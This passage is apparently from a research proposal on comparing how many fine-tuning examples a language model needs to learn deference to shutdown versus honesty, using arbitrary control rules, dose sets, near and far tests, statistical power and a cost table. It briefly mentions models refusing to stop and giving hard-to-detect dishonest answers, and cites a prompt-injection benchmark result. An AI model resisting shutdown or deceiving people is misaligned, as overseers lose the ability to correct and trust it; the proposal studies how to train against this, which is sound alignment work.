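**The arbitrary rule.** *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to read properties, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. A probe can score well because the activity contains the information or because the probe has memorized the answers. Hewitt and Liang therefore also trained each probe on a task in which every word had a randomly chosen label. A simple probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on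 the real task was much weaker evidence about the model.

When they cut the number of training examples, performance fell more on the random task than on the real one, which suggested that real parts of speech take fewer examples to learn. The same comparison would help interpret the counts for deference and honesty. If deference took 200 examples and the noon rule took 2,000, earlier training would seem to have given the model a large head start on deference. If both took 200, the model might learn any consistent rule quickly from these prompts.

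The control has to resemble the traits in more than its format. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a recent use of the method, drew its random labels so that the success rate matched the real task's. The noon rule does this by calling for each ending half of the time. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out a weakness in Hewitt and Liang's tasks, which is that a learner can only memorize each word and guess on new ones. The noon rule avoids this weakness because a model that learns it can apply it to times it has never seen.

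Tasks that look equally complex on paper may not be equally complex for the model, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a language model used as a probe learned a random task with meaningless labels to a surprisingly high 74% accuracy. Pretraining may help with some arbitrary rules and not others, so using two or three different rules would be safer than using one. A measure of task complexity like Vergara-Browne and colleagues' could help match them for complexity.

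### Doses, tests and cost

The researcher could train on sets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 examples, with each set containing the smaller ones. With a batch size of eight, one pass takes from 4 to 1,024 steps. To see how much the number of steps matters, the researcher can also train on the 512-example sets for 16 passes, which also takes 1,024 steps. A short pilot should come first, in case both traits level off before 128 examples.

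The near test would use new archive prompts. The far test would move the same three details to other settings, such as one where an assistant is drafting a speech and the speech's author tells it to change course. The far test is more important because gains on one benchmark may not carry over to others. When Chen and colleagues' agents optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it widened the gap by 12% on a second and closed only 2% of it on a third.

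Test prompts can also be closer to the training set than intended. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) checked for this by removing test situations that were too similar to any training situation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the measured shift was 23.3 points on all 60 items and 24.4 points on the 45 that remained after the strictest similarity cutoff, so close matches did not explain the shift.

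With 400 separate questions and one answer to each, the smallest detectable difference between two models scoring near 50% is about 10 points. Adding questions lowers this threshold but doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If scores from runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of 5 points, the smallest detectable difference between two averages of five runs is about 9 points, no matter how many questions are asked.

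The cost would be modest:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Runs per base model (3 rules × 2 directions × 5 doses × 5 seeds) | 150 |
| Extra runs with repeated examples, per base model | 30 |
| Total for three base models | 540 |
| Test questions (400 near, 400 far) | 800 |
| Test answers to judge | 432,000 |
| Target answers to write (8,192 prompts × 6) | 49,152 |

Training would take 270 GPU-hours at half an hour per run, Chen and colleagues' limit for models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and would cost about $1,100 at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. Writing and checking the examples would probably cost more. A second or third arbitrary rule would add 60 runs per base model.

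Before the main runs, the researcher should publish the prompts, the rule for excluding answers and the main measure. A sensible measure is the number of examples deference needs to reach 80% on the far test, divided by the number honesty needs. The plan could require the 95% interval for this ratio to be entirely above 1 in all three base models, or entirely below 1 in all three. It should also cover traits that never reach 80%, for which the result is "more than 8,192" examples, and curves that aren't parallel. If the curves aren't parallel, ratios at 60%, 70% and 80% would be better than a single ratio.

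### What matching takes away

One possible objection is that this design removes the differences that matter. In real use, honesty comes up constantly, while shutdown rarely does. Some dishonest answers are also hard to recognize, whereas refusing to stop is usually obvious. If deference is easier to train because its examples are short and its rule is clear, an experiment that equalizes length and clarity won't detect that advantage.

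The objection is right about training budgets, because a developer has to train on realistic prompts, including the disputed ones, and use as many examples as that takes. It also affects how to interpret a null result. If the matched experiment found no difference between deference and honesty, Potham and Harms could still hold that deference is simpler and argue that the experiment had made honesty just as simple.

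A comparison of natural datasets measures how much training each trait takes in practice, but it can't show why one trait took fewer examples. A matched experiment, in which the training material is equally good for every trait, tests whether a model learns one trait more readily than another.

A researcher could connect the matched and natural experiments by restoring the natural differences one at a time. Suppose both traits take 200 examples in the matched experiment. Honesty might still take 200 with natural answer lengths, 400 with everyday prompts as well, and 2,000 once the researcher also restores cases where people disagree about what honesty requires. Those disputed cases would then account for 1,600 of the 1,800 extra examples, and a developer could try to reduce that number by writing a clearer specification before paying for more examples.
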